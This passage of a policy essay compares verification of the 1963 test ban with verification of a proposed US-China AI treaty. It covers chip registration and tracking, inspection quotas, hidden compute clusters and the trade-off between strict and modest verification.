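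For this reason their complete agreement would also restrict some AI research. Inspecting research differs from inspecting buildings because a few people with ordinary computers might be able to break the rules. The draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and checks on where researchers work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), from the same institute, is entirely about this problem. A quota of site visits would do little to solve it.

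Starting with the largest data centres still seems the better choice. Governments could do it with existing methods, and it would give them a register of chips that a wider agreement would need anyway. But the first agreement should include a date for reviewing what it leaves out. The 1963 treaty set no such date, and the comprehensive treaty took another 33 years.

### Where the comparison fails

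The biggest difference in favour of inspection is that companies make and sell AI chips, so the chips can be registered in advance, which was impossible with earthquakes. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one company, TSMC, fabricates almost all of the most advanced processors, that three firms make the special memory AI chips use, and that only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could follow new chips from the production line to a declared data centre. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings. China's growing chip industry will make tracking harder, and tracking new chips does not help find those already sold.

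Inspection is harder for software because a model's owner can copy it to another country and run it on chips that nobody suspects. A country that learned something from a secret nuclear test still had to build weapons, which took factories and time. Finding the data centre after the weights have been copied elsewhere would prove a violation but might not undo it. Daley makes the same point, that discovering a forbidden run too late would give the other side information but no warning.

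A single missed violation might also matter more under an AI agreement than under a test ban. Penney concluded in 1963 that secret underground tests would not change the strategic balance, but it would be hard to be confident of that for a secret AI project. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. With a lead that small, one side could gain a great deal by continuing in secret for a year.

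Detection may get harder over time under an AI agreement, whereas seismology improved after 1963. Better algorithms and more efficient chips make smaller clusters more dangerous, and smaller clusters are harder to find. Secure monitoring features inside chips could reverse this at declared sites, but Scher and colleagues expect good ones to take another two to five years to develop. These features would not expose an undeclared building unless the chips inside it could report their location.

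A falling inspection quota would have suited a test ban, but an AI agreement might need a quota that rises as the size at which a cluster becomes dangerous falls. The draft treaty allows changes to its limit of 20 visits only if the United States and China both agree, so either could block an increase. It would be safer to write this adjustment into the treaty from the start.

### Strict or modest verification

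Supporters of strict verification can point out that a weak AI agreement might be worse than none. A country that obeyed it would slow its development while a cheater caught up or moved ahead, and the public might stop worrying because a treaty existed. Colonel Smith worried about the same kind of complacency in 1963. Scher and colleagues add that each government would assume the other was hiding chips, and this suspicion could destroy the agreement even if both were honest. They therefore reject voluntary declarations.

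Daley shows how strict demands can defeat a good agreement. If a government restricts access because it fears spying, the other side has more uncertainty, and opponents of the agreement there use that uncertainty to demand still more access, which makes the fear of spying worse. Some of their objections will be genuine, but others will be what Daley calls "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements." Decoupling was a real possibility in 1963, but it also gave opponents of a test ban a very convenient argument. Critics of an AI treaty could similarly always object that a slightly smaller, better-hidden cluster might escape detection.

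Without an agreement, every large cluster is legal and no inspectors visit any of them. McNamara compared the risks with and without a test ban, and the same comparison supports accepting some undetected cheating under an AI agreement, as long as the agreement would prevent much more activity than goes undetected.

How strict verification must be depends mostly on what the agreement asks a country to give up. Under Daley's plan, both sides could keep training models and would only have to announce the largest runs. If one side hid a run, the other would lose some warning but would not have fallen behind by obeying the rules. A 30 percent chance of finding a hidden cluster might be acceptable under that plan. It would be much too low for a treaty that stopped all advanced training, because a country that obeyed would be relying on the other side to have stopped as well.

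Even for the stricter treaty, an inspecting country should seek a right of entry that the suspect cannot veto, a complete register of chips and reliable monitoring at declared sites before it asks for more visits. Insisting on 20 visits would be a mistake if the government had to accept poor chip records in return.
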